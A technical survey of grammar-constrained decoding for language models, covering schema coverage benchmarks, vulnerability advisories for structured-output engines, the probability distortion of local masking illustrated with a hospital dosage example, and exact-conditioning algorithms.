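When *K* tokens remain, the method keeps a candidate token only if the output can be completed with at most *K* – 1 more. For example, if the limit is three tokens, the model may open one bracket because the ending `)x` fits in the remaining two. The method discards a second opening bracket because it would leave one token for an ending that needs three. The model must therefore close the bracket and write "x".

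For a real grammar, the parser's stack can take infinitely many forms, so the software computes the distances in advance only for stacks up to a chosen height. To do this, it counts the fewest tokens that can spell each grammar symbol. During generation, it runs a beam search, developing several partial outputs in parallel and keeping the most promising ones. The candidates at each step are the model's most probable tokens plus some chosen using the grammar, so the first token of a known ending is always included, even if the model assigns it a very low probability.

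Collura and colleagues prove that the method returns only valid outputs, and that it returns at least one if the computed distance from the start is within the limit. Otherwise, the software reports that it cannot certify a valid output. The computed distances may be too high, because a shorter ending might need a taller stack than the software considered. In that case, the method may refuse a task it could have completed, but it won't return a fragment.

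They tested the method on 100 JSON tasks with three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the share of outputs that matched the schema, as a range over the three models:

| Method | Limit of 120 tokens | Limit of 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 49–87% | not tested |
| SynCode | 77–88% | 79–92% |
| XGrammar | 85–88% | not tested |
| Guidance | 84–89% | 85–91% |
| Outlines | 89–90% | 91–93% |
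| Distance-guided decoding | 100% | not tested |

Raising the limit 34-fold barely helped the other tools. Collura and colleagues attribute this to models that keep opening nested objects and have no signal to start closing them. That can't be the whole explanation, because with the larger limit, all of SynCode's outputs for one Llama model were complete, well-formed JSON, yet 17% still violated the schema. A sound mask for the schema would have blocked those violations, so the tool must have enforced a weaker rule. Part of the new method's advantage probably comes from using a separate grammar for each schema.

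On 1,034 database questions, the method also raised the share of queries that returned the right result, from 54% without constraints to 61% for the larger Llama model and from 61% to 63% for Qwen2.5-7B. In a third test, the models translated 6,185 drone instructions into linear temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events, such as "visit room A before room B". All the formulas were well-formed, but even the best model's formulas matched the instructions in only 32% of cases, and a drone following the others would carry out the wrong task.

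Distance-guided decoding is slow. A database query took the larger Llama model about 10 seconds, compared with 0.9 seconds without constraints, and preparing the SQL grammar for up to three nested queries took 3 hours and 40 minutes. (A JSON schema took about 0.3 seconds.)

The method also depends heavily on the beam search. When Collura and colleagues limited it to one partial output at a time, that model's share of correct query results fell from about 60% to 22%, compared with 54% without any constraint. Every query was still valid SQL. With only one candidate from the model, the software often had to fall back on tokens from the grammar.

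### How much of JSON Schema the engines enforce

The guarantee covers the rule the engine enforces, which may differ from the schema the developer wrote. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) measured this difference for six engines, using 9,558 real schemas from sources including public code repositories, function definitions for AI tools, and configuration files for Kubernetes, a system for managing servers.

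Geng and colleagues call a schema truly covered if the engine allows all outputs that match it and no others. They could not measure this directly because most schemas permit infinitely many outputs, so they counted how many schemas each engine accepted without an error and how many then led to a valid output. They generated one output per schema and allowed 40 seconds each for preparation and generation. In the table, the first figure in each cell is the percentage of schemas accepted, and the second is the percentage that led to a valid output. The last three columns contain schemas from GitHub, sorted by number of fields.

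| Engine | Function calls | 10–30 fields | 30–100 fields | 100–500 fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 100 / 90 | 100 / 65 | 100 / 38 | 100 / 13 |
| Guidance | 98 / 96 | 90 / 86 | 79 / 69 | 60 / 41 |
| llama.cpp | 98 / 95 | 85 / 75 | 77 / 57 | 61 / 39 |
| XGrammar | 100 / 93 | 91 / 79 | 79 / 52 | 69 / 28 |
| Outlines | 99 / 95 | 86 / 59 | 72 / 29 | 47 / 3 |
| OpenAI | 89 / 89 | 30 / 29 | 13 / 12 | 9 / 9 |
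| Gemini | 86 / 86 | 8 / 7 | under 1 | under 1 |

The open-source engines accepted most schemas but often failed to produce valid output for the larger ones. Some of these failures were timeouts, including most of those with Outlines. OpenAI and Google rejected most of the GitHub schemas, but OpenAI's output was valid for nearly all those it accepted. The rates of valid output are not fully comparable, because the open-source engines ran with a one-billion-parameter Llama model and the two companies used their own models.

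The second figure can also flatter an engine. Even without any constraint, the small model produced valid output for 90% of the function calls, so an engine with a much too permissive mask would still have scored well there. Geng and colleagues therefore also used the official JSON Schema Test Suite, which contains examples of valid and invalid data for each feature of the notation. An engine passed a test only if its masks allowed all the valid examples and blocked all the invalid ones. The next table shows in how many of the 45 categories each type of failure occurred at least once:

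| Engine | Could not process the schema | Blocked valid data | Allowed invalid data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlines | 42 | 16 | 8 |
| llama.cpp | 37 | 18 | 7 |
| Guidance | 25 | 7 | 1 |
| XGrammar | 3 | 5 | 38 |

XGrammar processed almost every schema, but in 38 categories it let through data that the schema forbids. Guidance rejected far more schemas and enforced the rest almost without exception. Guidance's behaviour is safer for a hospital. If an engine rejects a schema with a maximum dose, the developer finds out before the system goes into service, but if it accepts the schema and ignores the maximum, the developer may not find out until the system produces an order that exceeds it.

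These figures date from January 2025 and come from the Guidance project itself, which publishes the benchmark. Li and colleagues have since replaced XGrammar's design with XGrammar-2, and the other engines have also changed, but rules can still be ignored. *DigitalOcean measured structured output under load, and its own managed endpoint slipped* (2026) describes a test that Manikandan Kurup ran for the cloud company DigitalOcean. In September 2026, XGrammar in Kurup's setup, running in strict mode, silently ignored three constraints that another engine enforced. All three lacked a stated data type, as would happen if a developer gave a dose a minimum of zero without also declaring it to be a number.

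Some JSON Schema features are difficult for any engine to enforce. The keyword "uniqueItems", for example, requires all items in a list to be different. According to the JSON Schema organisation's website, an engine can enforce this only if it remembers every earlier item, and the list can grow without limit. Neither a finite automaton nor a context-free grammar can express this rule for lists of unlimited length. Many tools therefore support only part of JSON Schema or check the remaining rules after generation. Developers can also check the output themselves with an ordinary validation program, which is the simplest way to detect a rule that the engine has dropped.

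### Exceptions in commercial services

The commercial services have limits of this kind too, and *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) notes that the strictness of enforcement varies by vendor and version. *ExtractBench* (2026) tested the structured-output modes of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 210 tasks that involved extracting data from documents. Each provider rejected some of the schemas. None of them produced a valid output for company reports to the US financial regulator, which had a schema of 369 fields. A service that rejects a schema returns no data, whereas a model given a normal prompt can get most of a large form right, and a program can save the usable part.

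OpenAI's launch announcement for structured outputs lists two further exceptions. The output may not match the schema if the model refuses an unsafe request, or if generation reaches the token limit or another stopping condition before the object is complete. Anthropic's documentation describes the same two cases. In both services, the response includes a field that indicates what happened, which the calling program should read before parsing the output.

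The exception for refusals is useful because a refusal is ordinary text, which a strict mask for the hospital's order would forbid from the first word. The model could then only fill in a drug, a dose and a unit, even if the dictation was unintelligible. Organisations that run an engine on their own machines may not have a separate channel for refusals. They can allow refusals in the schema instead, for example by permitting either an order or an object with the single field "cannot_process".

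Truncation may appear only when a service is busy. Kurup sent between 1 and 400 simultaneous requests to a server running vLLM and XGrammar, and every response it returned matched its schema. In DigitalOcean's managed service, the share of valid responses fell from 100% to about 85% under load because outputs ended early. A developer who tests one request at a time would not see this problem. Repeating a truncated request with the same limit tends to reproduce the failure and adds to the load. Kurup therefore recommends checking, in order, whether the output ended normally, parses, matches the schema, and makes sense.

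Truncated JSON is easy to detect because the last closing brace is missing. In other formats, truncation can go unnoticed. If a model writes one order per line and stops after the third of five, the output looks like a complete list of three orders. The loss would be detectable if the mask required the number of orders at the top or an end line at the bottom.

### Schemas as a means of attack

An engine must process a schema before enforcing it. In many services, the schema arrives with the request, so anyone who can send a request can also submit a schema that the engine's developers did not expect. Since April 2025, official vulnerability databases have listed several flaws that could allow a single schema or a series of them to slow down or stop a server.

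According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-55574* (2026), an advisory from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, vLLM passed users' regular expressions to the engine without a time limit. A short pattern can require a very large automaton. The 20-character pattern `((a{100}){100}){100}` describes a string of a million a's, so its automaton needs more than a million states, and each further layer of repetition multiplies this number by 100. Outlines checked patterns for unsupported features but not for complexity, and XGrammar received them unchecked. One request could therefore hang a server process. Version 0.24.0 of vLLM fixed the flaw in July 2026.

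That fix missed lm-format-enforcer, a third engine that vLLM supports. NVD's *CVE-2026-73556*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, states that an attacker could occupy a processor core and stall structured output without logging in. OSV's *CVE-2026-73556*, from a database of flaws in open-source software, calls this flaw a "missed sibling" of the July one. Version 0.26.0 fixed it.

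Other attacks relied on size or nesting. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-25048* (2026) reports that deeply nested syntax could crash XGrammar until version 0.1.32, a flaw with a severity score of 8.7 out of 10. OSV's *CVE-2025-58446* (2025) describes a grammar optimisation in XGrammar 0.1.23 that took extremely long on grammars of more than 100,000 characters. A long list of permitted values was enough to trigger the slowdown, which version 0.1.24 fixed.

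An earlier flaw was in XGrammar's cache, which keeps compiled grammars in memory for reuse. Before version 0.1.18 the cache had no size limit, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-32381* (2025), so an attacker could fill the memory by sending many short requests, each with a new schema. GitLab's *GHSA-hf3c-wxg2-49q9* (2025) notes that vLLM used XGrammar by default and made it available through its standard interface, so operators could be vulnerable without having chosen the engine. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48942* (2025) reports that a single invalid JSON schema could shut down a vLLM server in versions from 0.8.0 up to the fix in 0.9.0.

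The flaws in these advisories affect whether the server responds, and none of the advisories describes a wrong mask. In a hospital, an unresponsive server means that orders arrive late or staff have to enter them by hand. Updating the software fixes the known flaws. An operator can also accept only schemas from a fixed list, so that hostile ones never reach the engine. This is easy for a pharmacy with one order form, but harder for an AI agent that loads tools from outside suppliers.

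## How masking changes which valid output is chosen

A correct mask prevents invalid output, but it also changes how often the model produces each valid output. In the first hospital example, where every spelling of the unit was a single token, masking gave the same result as checking finished orders and retrying. The two methods can differ greatly when a unit takes several tokens.

Suppose the clinician dictates micrograms again, so the right unit is "mcg". The model starts the unit with the token `m` with probability 0.9 and with the token `mcg` with probability 0.1. After `m`, it writes "micrograms" with probability 0.99 and "mg" with probability 0.01. After `mcg`, it closes the field correctly with probability 0.9 and otherwise adds something that the schema forbids. These numbers are invented.

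| Unit in the order | No constraint | Local masking | Exact conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| mcg (right) | 9% | 10% | 91% |
| mg (a thousandfold overdose) | 0.9% | 90% | 9% |
| anything else (rejected) | 90.1% | 0% | 0% |

Local masking, the method described so far, removes forbidden tokens at each step and rescales the probabilities of the rest. At the first step, the mask allows both `m` and `mcg`, because `m` can still become "mg", so their probabilities stay at 0.9 and 0.1. After `m`, the mask forbids the rest of "micrograms", and rescaling raises the probability of "g" from 0.01 to 1. Nine in ten sampled orders then contain an overdose that the pharmacy's software accepts. Greedy decoding produces this overdose every time, because `m` is the more probable first token and only "g" can follow it.

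Exact conditioning samples only from valid outputs and keeps their relative probabilities under the model. The model writes a valid order with "mcg" 9% of the time and one with "mg" 0.9% of the time, so exact conditioning produces "mcg" ten times as often as "mg". Retrying until an order is valid has the same effect, but only 9.9% of attempts succeed, so each order takes about ten attempts on average.

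### Where the difference comes from

Let *L* be the set of acceptable outputs and *p(y)* the model's probability of writing the complete output *y*. Exact conditioning divides the probability of every acceptable output by the same number, the total probability of all of them:

$$p(y \mid L) = \frac{p(y)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y' \in L} p(y')$$

Local masking divides at every step by the total probability of the tokens allowed there. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* calls this total the feasible mass, written α, and derives the resulting probability of an acceptable output:

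$$q(y) = \frac{p(y)}{\prod_t \alpha(y_{<t})}$$

Here *y<sub>&lt;t</sub>* is the output before step *t*. The product in the denominator depends on the path. The feasible mass on the path to "mg" is 1 at the first step and 0.01 at the second, so masking raises the probability of "mg" from 0.009 to 0.9. The feasible mass on the path to "mcg" is 1 and then 0.9, so masking raises its probability only from 0.09 to 0.1. Local masking therefore favours outputs that pass through steps where the model put most of its probability on forbidden tokens.

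A program could carry out exact conditioning one token at a time if it weighted each candidate token *v* by its prospects:

$$p(v \mid w, L) \propto p(v \mid w) \cdot c(wv)$$

The factor *c(wv)* is the probability that the model, generating without constraints after the text *wv*, ends with an acceptable output. It is 0.01 for `m` and 0.9 for `mcg`, which gives weights of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, again a ratio of one to ten. Park, Wang and colleagues named this factor "expected future grammaticality" in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (2024). They point out that local masking in effect sets it to 1 for every viable prefix, however unlikely the model is to complete that prefix acceptably.

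Computing the factor exactly requires adding up the probabilities of all acceptable continuations. Dang and Ermon could do this for diffusion models within a round because the positions are independent. In an ordinary language model, each token's probability depends on all the text before it, so two texts that leave the grammar in the same state still need separate calculations.

Park and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a grammar that accepts 00000 and every five-digit binary string starting with 1. They prompted the model Mixtral for a binary string ending in 1. It produced one about 90% of the time without a constraint, but 30% of the time under local masking. About half the masked outputs started with 0, and the mask then forced four more zeros.

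Researchers usually measure the distortion with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_y q(y) \log \frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

The divergence is zero if the two distributions agree and grows as they become more different. In the hospital example, the divergence of local masking from exact conditioning is about 1.84, using natural logarithms. For real tasks, *Z* is unknown, so several papers compare the outputs with the unconstrained model instead. This adds the same constant to every method's score on a task, so the scores can rank methods, but their ratios are hard to interpret.

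### Learning from earlier attempts

Park's team also proposed adaptive sampling with approximate expected futures (ASAp), the first algorithm that provably converges to exact conditioning. ASAp starts as local masking, with *c* set to 1 for all viable prefixes. After each output, it works backward through the text, lowers the estimates of *c* by the probability that the mask removed, and uses the new estimates for the next output.

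In the hospital example, the first order is as likely to be wrong as under local masking. If it contains "mg", ASAp has recorded that *c* is only 0.01 after `m`, and the probability that the second order is right is 0.1/(0.009 + 0.1), or about 92%. Once ASAp has also sampled `mcg`, the proportions are exact. These corrections help a user who needs many outputs for the same request, but a hospital needs only one order for each dictation.

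The estimates never fall below the true values and converge to them as the number of outputs goes to infinity, but convergence can be very slow. The experiments used 2,000 outputs from Mistral-7B for each of 36 problems in program synthesis and sentence parsing. On one string-processing problem, ASAp produced a correct program 1,588 times and local masking only 12 times. On another, ASAp was correct 69 times and local masking 363 times, because the bias of local masking happened to favour the most likely answer. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that progress can stall because ASAp has to discover each error before it can avoid it, and the number of possible errors can grow exponentially with output length.

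Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*, avoid the biased early outputs by starting from retrying instead of masking. Their method, CARS, goes through these steps:

1. The model writes an output, and the software excludes only the continuations it has already recorded as invalid.
2. The software checks every position along this output and records all the tokens that the rule forbids there, including those the model did not choose.
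3. It subtracts their probability from future attempts, so that no later attempt can repeat any of these errors.
4. It returns the output if it is valid and otherwise starts again.

Every output that CARS returns, including the first, follows exact conditioning. In the hospital example, the first attempt usually ends in "micrograms" and fails. The software then records that `m` is unlikely to lead to a valid order, and the second attempt succeeds about 91% of the time. CARS needs an average of two attempts per order, compared with ten for simple retrying.

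Real tasks are harder, such as fuzzing, which finds software bugs by feeding a program many varied inputs. In fuzzing tests, an older adaptive method that records only the errors it has made still rejected more than 99% of outputs after 1,000 samples. CARS rejected 70 to 95% after 100 samples, so it still needed between three and twenty attempts on average for each valid output. The number of attempts has no upper limit, so a system with a deadline needs a fallback.

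### Developing several outputs in parallel

Sequential Monte Carlo builds several partial outputs, called particles, at once. In *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) applied it to constrained generation and reported that it takes about as much computation as beam search. In the version that builds on local masking, each particle adds one allowed token at a time, and the software multiplies the particle's weight by the feasible mass at that step. Periodically, the software draws a new set of particles in proportion to their weights, which tends to copy those with high weights and drop those with low weights. At the end, it draws one particle as the answer, again in proportion to the weights.

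Suppose nine of ten particles start the unit with `m` and one starts it with `mcg`. After the next step, the nine each have a weight of 0.01 and the one has a weight of 0.9, so the software picks "mcg" with probability 0.9/0.99, or 91%. However, all ten particles start with `m` in 35% of cases (0.9<sup>10</sup>), and then the software can only pick "mg". Averaged over all cases, ten particles give the right unit about 61% of the time and a hundred particles about 90%. The method guarantees exact conditioning only in the limit of infinitely many particles, and a user cannot tell from a single answer whether there were enough.

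The weights require the feasible mass, and computing it normally means checking every token in the vocabulary. This is fast for grammars but can be far too slow if the rule is an arbitrary program, such as a simulator. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) is one attempt to use sequential Monte Carlo with rules on meaning as well as form. Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, instead check only the tokens that the model is likely to choose:

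1. The software draws a token from the model's probabilities and checks it. If the rule forbids the token, the software removes it and draws again.
2. It keeps the first allowed token, which has the same distribution as a token chosen with a full mask.
3. It continues drawing in the same way until it finds an allowed token a second time, which may be the same one.
4. It estimates the feasible mass from the rejections:

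$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{1 - \psi}{n + 1}$$

Here ψ is the total probability of the tokens rejected before the first success, and *n* is the number of rejections across both rounds. After `m` in the hospital example, the estimate is 0.005 in 99% of cases and 0.5 or 1 in the rest, so its average is exactly 0.01, the true feasible mass. Sequential Monte Carlo remains valid with estimates that are right on average, although they add some noise.

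Lipkin's team tested the method with Llama 3.1 8B. The uncorrected version uses the same sampler without weights, so it is equivalent to local masking, and the corrected version uses five particles. For molecules, the table gives the average score on a measure of drug-likeness that runs from 0 to 1. For the other tasks, it gives the share of successful outputs. The average time per task is in brackets:

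| Task | No constraint | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 53% (0.8 s) | 57% (1.1 s) | 61% (5.3 s) |
| JSON documents | 68% (2.4 s) | 78% (3.8 s) | 90% (10.5 s) |
| Goals for a planning program | 3% (1.1 s) | 18% (0.8 s) | 53% (2.6 s) |
| Molecules | 0.15 (0.5 s) | 0.57 (0.6 s) | 0.57 (1.5 s) |
| Text patterns | 57% (0.1 s) | 99% (0.1 s) | 99% (0.4 s) |

The correction helped only in the first three tasks. The checks for those tasks allow some tokens that cannot lead to a valid output, while the check in the other two allows a token only if a valid ending exists. Part of the gain therefore comes from abandoning outputs that could no longer become valid. For the JSON documents, success meant matching the schema, which a sound mask would have achieved without weights.

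The sampler saves a lot of time on rules that are slow to check. On the text patterns, it was about 50 times as fast as checking the whole vocabulary, and it typically checked only two or three tokens per step. It gets faster as the model's own choices fit the rule better.

### Revising a finished or partial output

Another approach starts with a locally masked output and improves it. Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, use a Markov chain, a sequence of random steps in which each result depends only on the one before. At each step, the software cuts the current output *y* at a random position and has the model rewrite the rest under local masking. It then replaces *y* with the new version *y′* with this probability:

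$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{p(y')\, r(y \mid y')}{p(y)\, r(y' \mid y)}\right\}$$

The term *r(y′ | y)* is the probability that a rewrite of *y* produces *y′*. It corrects for the bias of local masking, which proposes some outputs much too often. The unknown total *Z* cancels out, so the software needs only the model's probabilities for the two outputs.

In the hospital example, suppose the software rewrites the whole unit at every step. It always accepts a change from "mg" to "mcg" and accepts the reverse change only one time in 90. Because a rewrite proposes "mcg" only 10% of the time, the order is right in only 66% of cases after ten steps. Each step can take as much computation as generating a new output. But every intermediate result is valid, so the software can stop at any time, and more steps always bring the distribution closer to exact conditioning.

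Anaya Gonzalez's team tested this on fuzzing the database engine SQLite, where simple retrying was impractical because only 2 of 500 unconstrained outputs were valid. They used each method to generate 100 starting inputs for a standard fuzzing tool. In an hour, the tool reached 28.3% of SQLite's code branches with inputs from local masking and 33.7% with inputs from ten steps of the best Markov chain. That chain mainly rewrites the parts where the model is uncertain, and it came least close to exact conditioning of the three variants they tried. A closer match to the exact distribution therefore does not always produce more useful outputs.

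*AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) revises the output while the model is still writing it. The paper gives a real case that closely resembles the hospital example. A programmer using PyTorch 2.0 wants to compute the rank of a matrix. The model's most likely output is `matrix_rank` (57%), which no longer exists in this version, followed by the correct `linalg.matrix_rank` (19%). `matrix_power`, which does something else, has a probability of only 0.2%. Under local masking, `matrix_power` becomes the most likely output at 58%, because the mask forbids `rank` only after the model has written `matrix_`.

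AdapTrack keeps estimates of *c*, as ASAp does, but applies them immediately. When the mask forbids `rank`, which had 99.6% of the probability at that step, AdapTrack recalculates the probability of the earlier token `matrix`, which falls from 60.46% to 0.55%. It then keeps `matrix` with a probability of 0.55/60.46, or about 0.9%, and otherwise goes back and chooses a different token. In the hospital example, AdapTrack would usually discard `m` as soon as the mask forbids "micrograms", and the first order would be right 91% of the time.

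The proof guarantees that AdapTrack preserves the model's relative probabilities only among the outputs it has explored, so the result can still deviate from exact conditioning when a better output starts with a token it has not tried. AdapTrack still produced large gains in tests on renamed functions, where the model's first choice is often forbidden. In 1,000 code files from GitHub, Qwen2.5 Coder 7B correctly completed a call to an older TensorFlow function in 22% of cases without a constraint, 36% with local masking and 49% with AdapTrack. On a synthetic test with 419 such functions, DeepSeek Coder's success rate rose from 11% with local masking to 51% with AdapTrack. On general programming tasks, the gains over local masking were at most about five percentage points.

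On the synthetic test, AdapTrack ran the model 20 to 60% more often than local masking, which takes much less computation than drawing ten complete outputs. Backtracking two to eight tokens was enough to get most of the benefit. An application that shows or executes text as the model writes it would have to hold back at least that many tokens.

### Learning the correction in advance

All these methods do extra work for every request. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, August 2026) proposed a small controller, SHIM, that estimates *c* before the system goes into service. For each grammar, the model writes 1,000 outputs without a constraint. At every token, the software records the parser state, the lexer state and the token, and labels the record by whether the finished output was valid. The software then trains a small statistical model on these records to predict the chance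 of a valid ending. During generation, SHIM multiplies each allowed token's probability by this prediction and rescales the results.

The mask still guarantees valid output, but the predictions may be wrong. On 12 of 14 grammars for bit-vector formulas, a simple version based on logistic regression had a lower KL divergence than local masking. The divergence fell from 0.248 to 0.002 in the best case and rose from 0.016 to 0.031 on one of the other two grammars. The controller took 2.5 seconds per output, compared with 3.0 seconds for local masking, because better early choices led to shorter outputs. ASAp took 16.6 seconds, and its divergence was higher than that of local masking on most of the grammars, although Özgü and colleagues gave it only 100 samples per grammar.

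The same version improved results on three of four database queries and worsened them on the fourth. A simpler version that looks only at the next token raised the divergence on one query from 0.08 to 1.99. Several columns in that database had nearly identical names, and the next token alone was not enough to tell them apart.

SHIM's predictions don't take the user's request into account. If most dictations in the training data are in micrograms, the controller learns that `m` usually leads to a rejected order and lowers its probability. When a clinician dictates milligrams, the right unit also starts with `m`, so the controller pushes the model towards "mcg", a thousandfold underdose. A hospital would have to test the controller separately for each unit, because a good average could hide this error.

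Training can also change the language model itself. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) has a model generate several valid outputs for each input. A frozen copy of the original model scores them by how probable they are without the mask and by how well the input can be reconstructed from them. Training then makes high-scoring outputs more likely. On three tasks, this improved results by an average of 9.8 points over greedy decoding with a mask, with no extra computation during use. The method doesn't aim to preserve the original model's relative probabilities of valid outputs, so exact conditioning isn't the standard for judging it.

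### When the distortion is negligible

The two formulas above also show when local masking is harmless. Both methods divide *p(y)* by a number no greater than 1, so neither lowers the probability of an acceptable output. If the unconstrained model already writes acceptable outputs 99% of the time, the two distributions therefore agree on at least 99% of their probability, and the chance of any particular result, such as a wrong unit, differs between them by at most one percentage point. In general, the difference is at most 1 – *Z*.

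A developer can estimate *Z* by running the model without a mask on typical requests and measuring the fraction of outputs that are valid. In a safety-critical system, even a difference of one percentage point may be too much. If exact conditioning gave the wrong unit in 0.1% of orders, local masking could raise this to 1.1%, eleven times as many. The developer should also estimate *Z* separately for different kinds of request, since it may be high on average but low for a rare drug whose name the model usually misspells.

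A low *Z* does not always cause distortion. Suppose the model would start 99% of its answers with "Here is the order:" and only 1% with the opening brace that the schema requires. The mask forces the brace, but every acceptable output starts with it, so the factor of 0.01 cancels out and the relative probabilities of those outputs stay the same. The AdapTrack paper suggests a similar explanation for why local masking did about as well as AdapTrack on one set of formula problems, which is that the share of forbidden tokens may have been roughly equal on all paths. A forced opening could still make the model's answers less accurate, but exact conditioning would force the same opening.

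The small converter from the first hospital example would help more here than any of these algorithms. If the schema also allowed "micrograms", local masking followed by the converter would give the right unit in 99.1% of orders, compared with 91% for exact conditioning under the original schema.

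## Whether constraints make answers less accurate

The calculations so far changed only the mask and kept the model and prompt fixed. A developer who switches to structured output usually also adds a description of the schema to the prompt, and the model may have less room to work out the answer before giving it. Since 2024, researchers have disagreed about whether answers get worse and, if so, which of these changes is responsible.

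### The dispute over *Let Me Speak Freely*

*Let Me Speak Freely* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, August 2024) compared three ways of getting a formatted answer. The strictest was a provider's JSON mode. The second asked for a format in the prompt but did not enforce it. The third let the model answer in ordinary language, then used another call to convert the answer to the format.

Converted answers were nearly as accurate as unrestricted ones because both started from the same text, but the conversion sometimes introduced errors. The stricter formats lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks, such as school mathematics. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* puts the losses in this study and two similar ones at 10 to 30%. In classification, however, Gemini 1.5 Flash did much better in JSON mode on DDXPlus, a set of medical diagnosis cases. Tam's team suggested that limiting the possible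 answers reduces mistakes in choosing one.

Three months later, Kurt replied in *Say What You Mean* on behalf of dottxt, which makes Outlines and has a commercial interest in the question. He argued that the comparison was unfair because the structured and unstructured tests used unequal prompts. If one prompt explains the task better, a gap in accuracy may be due to the prompt rather than the format. Later studies have therefore tried to change one thing at a time.

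### Leaving room for reasoning

Part of the loss occurs because constraints can stop a model from writing out its working before it answers. A language model does a fixed amount of computation per token, so writing fewer tokens before the answer leaves it less computation to reach one. Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues formalised this as a theorem in *CRANE* (2025). According to the summary in *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026), a model whose grammar allows only finitely many outputs, with no reasoning before them, can solve only problems in the complexity class TC<sup>0</sup>.

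TC<sup>0</sup> contains the problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve, provided that the number of gates doesn't grow too fast with the input. A grammar that allows only finitely many outputs limits their length, so the model runs a limited number of times however long the problem is. Without that limit, the model's working can get longer as the problem does. The theorem is about this growth and doesn't predict whether a model will get a particular calculation right. Multiplying two numbers, for instance, is within TC<sup>0</sup>.

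Banerjee's team proposed letting the grammar allow free text before the structured part. Suppose a clinician dictates "two micrograms per kilo" for a patient who weighs 68 kg. If the structured order begins with the dose, the model has to produce 136 without any working. If a text field called "working" comes before "dose", the model can first write "2 × 68 = 136". The field has to come first because working written after the dose cannot change it.

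*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* gives an example of what happens without such a field. Asked to solve 3(2*x* – 1) = 81 and return an object with only an "answer" field, a model wrote 27. The correct answer is 14, and 27 is the intermediate value of 2*x* – 1.

The model can reason before it starts the JSON object. In January 2026, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues proposed letting it reason freely until it writes a trigger token, and applying the mask only after that. The trigger can be the marker that normally ends the output, so that the structured answer begins where the model would otherwise have stopped. If the receiving software needs structure from the first token, another program must first remove the reasoning.

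### The prompt or the mask

Schall and de Melo (2025) tested 11 models in *The Hidden Cost of Structure* and found that the effect of constraints depends on how a model was trained. Constraints often helped base models, which have only learned to continue text. Instruction-tuned models, which have had further training to follow requests, often did worse on tasks that required them to write text but held steady on classification. The token probabilities suggest a reason for this drop, since constraints pushed models away from their most likely phrasing and into wording to which they gave a lower probability. Examples in the prompt helped constrained models more than unconstrained ones.

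Lee's team separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of the mask that enforces it by running the same prompts with and without the mask. They tested six open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and four commercial models on mathematics, science and logic, using four formats (JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX). The open-weight models gave 72 combinations of model, test and format. Accuracy changed significantly in 39 of them, and in 36 of those the change was already present without the mask. On average, asking for the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for the mask.

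Asking for a format seems to make models cut their answers short. The structured answer was shorter than the free one in 71% of cases, and the typical difference was 162 tokens. Accuracy fell most where the length changed most, with or without a mask. Letting a model think in a hidden scratchpad before answering removed most of the loss, as did having it answer freely and then reformat the answer in a second call. The second call was safer, as it significantly improved 42 of the 72 combinations and worsened 2, whereas the scratchpad improved 43 and worsened 11.

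Three of the four commercial models lost little or no accuracy when asked for a format. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) also reports that one prompting technique can severely harm weaker models while making no difference to strong ones. It cites a causal analysis in which the format had no effect in 43 of 48 scenarios. None of these tests covers the leading commercial models of late 2026.

A mask can still make answers much less accurate in particular cases. GPT-5.4 nano answered 89% of the mathematics problems correctly in free text and about three points fewer when asked for XML without a mask. With a mask for XML, its score fell to about 30%, and it often filled the answer field with a placeholder such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." The older GPT-5 nano scored 87% with the same prompt and mask. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained the newer model for masked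 JSON and that this training didn't carry over to other formats. Testing only JSON would have missed the problem.

*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* reaches the opposite conclusion about the cause. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, a 14-billion-parameter model scored 76.0% with a plain prompt, 70.8% when the prompt described the schema and 47.6% when a mask enforced it. The other five models showed the same pattern, so the paper attributes the drop to the mask. The schema had a list of steps before the answer, so the drop can't be due to a lack of room for reasoning.

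Much of the disagreement probably comes from how answers are counted. The 70.8% figure includes correct answers in the wrong format. The same paper also reports scores that count only answers that are both correct and valid. On that measure, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 47.0% with a prompt that demanded JSON and 47.6% with a mask. The two scores are within four points of each other for all six models, and the mask's score is never more than 0.4 points lower. The prompts may not have been identical, but the mask evidently didn't reduce the number of correct answers that a program could use. The correct answers that were lost were ones a person could have read but a parser would have rejected.

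Lee's team had a related scoring problem, because their first automatic scorer failed to recognize correct mathematics answers in unfamiliar markup. When they had a language model judge the answers instead, the measured loss in accuracy on that test shrank from 10.1 to 6.6 points.

### Writing a draft first

Whatever the cause, separating reasoning from formatting helps. The method in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, draft-conditioned constrained decoding, has two steps:

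1. The model answers the request freely, with no mask and no required format.
2. The software adds this draft to the prompt, and the same model or a smaller one writes the structured answer under the mask.

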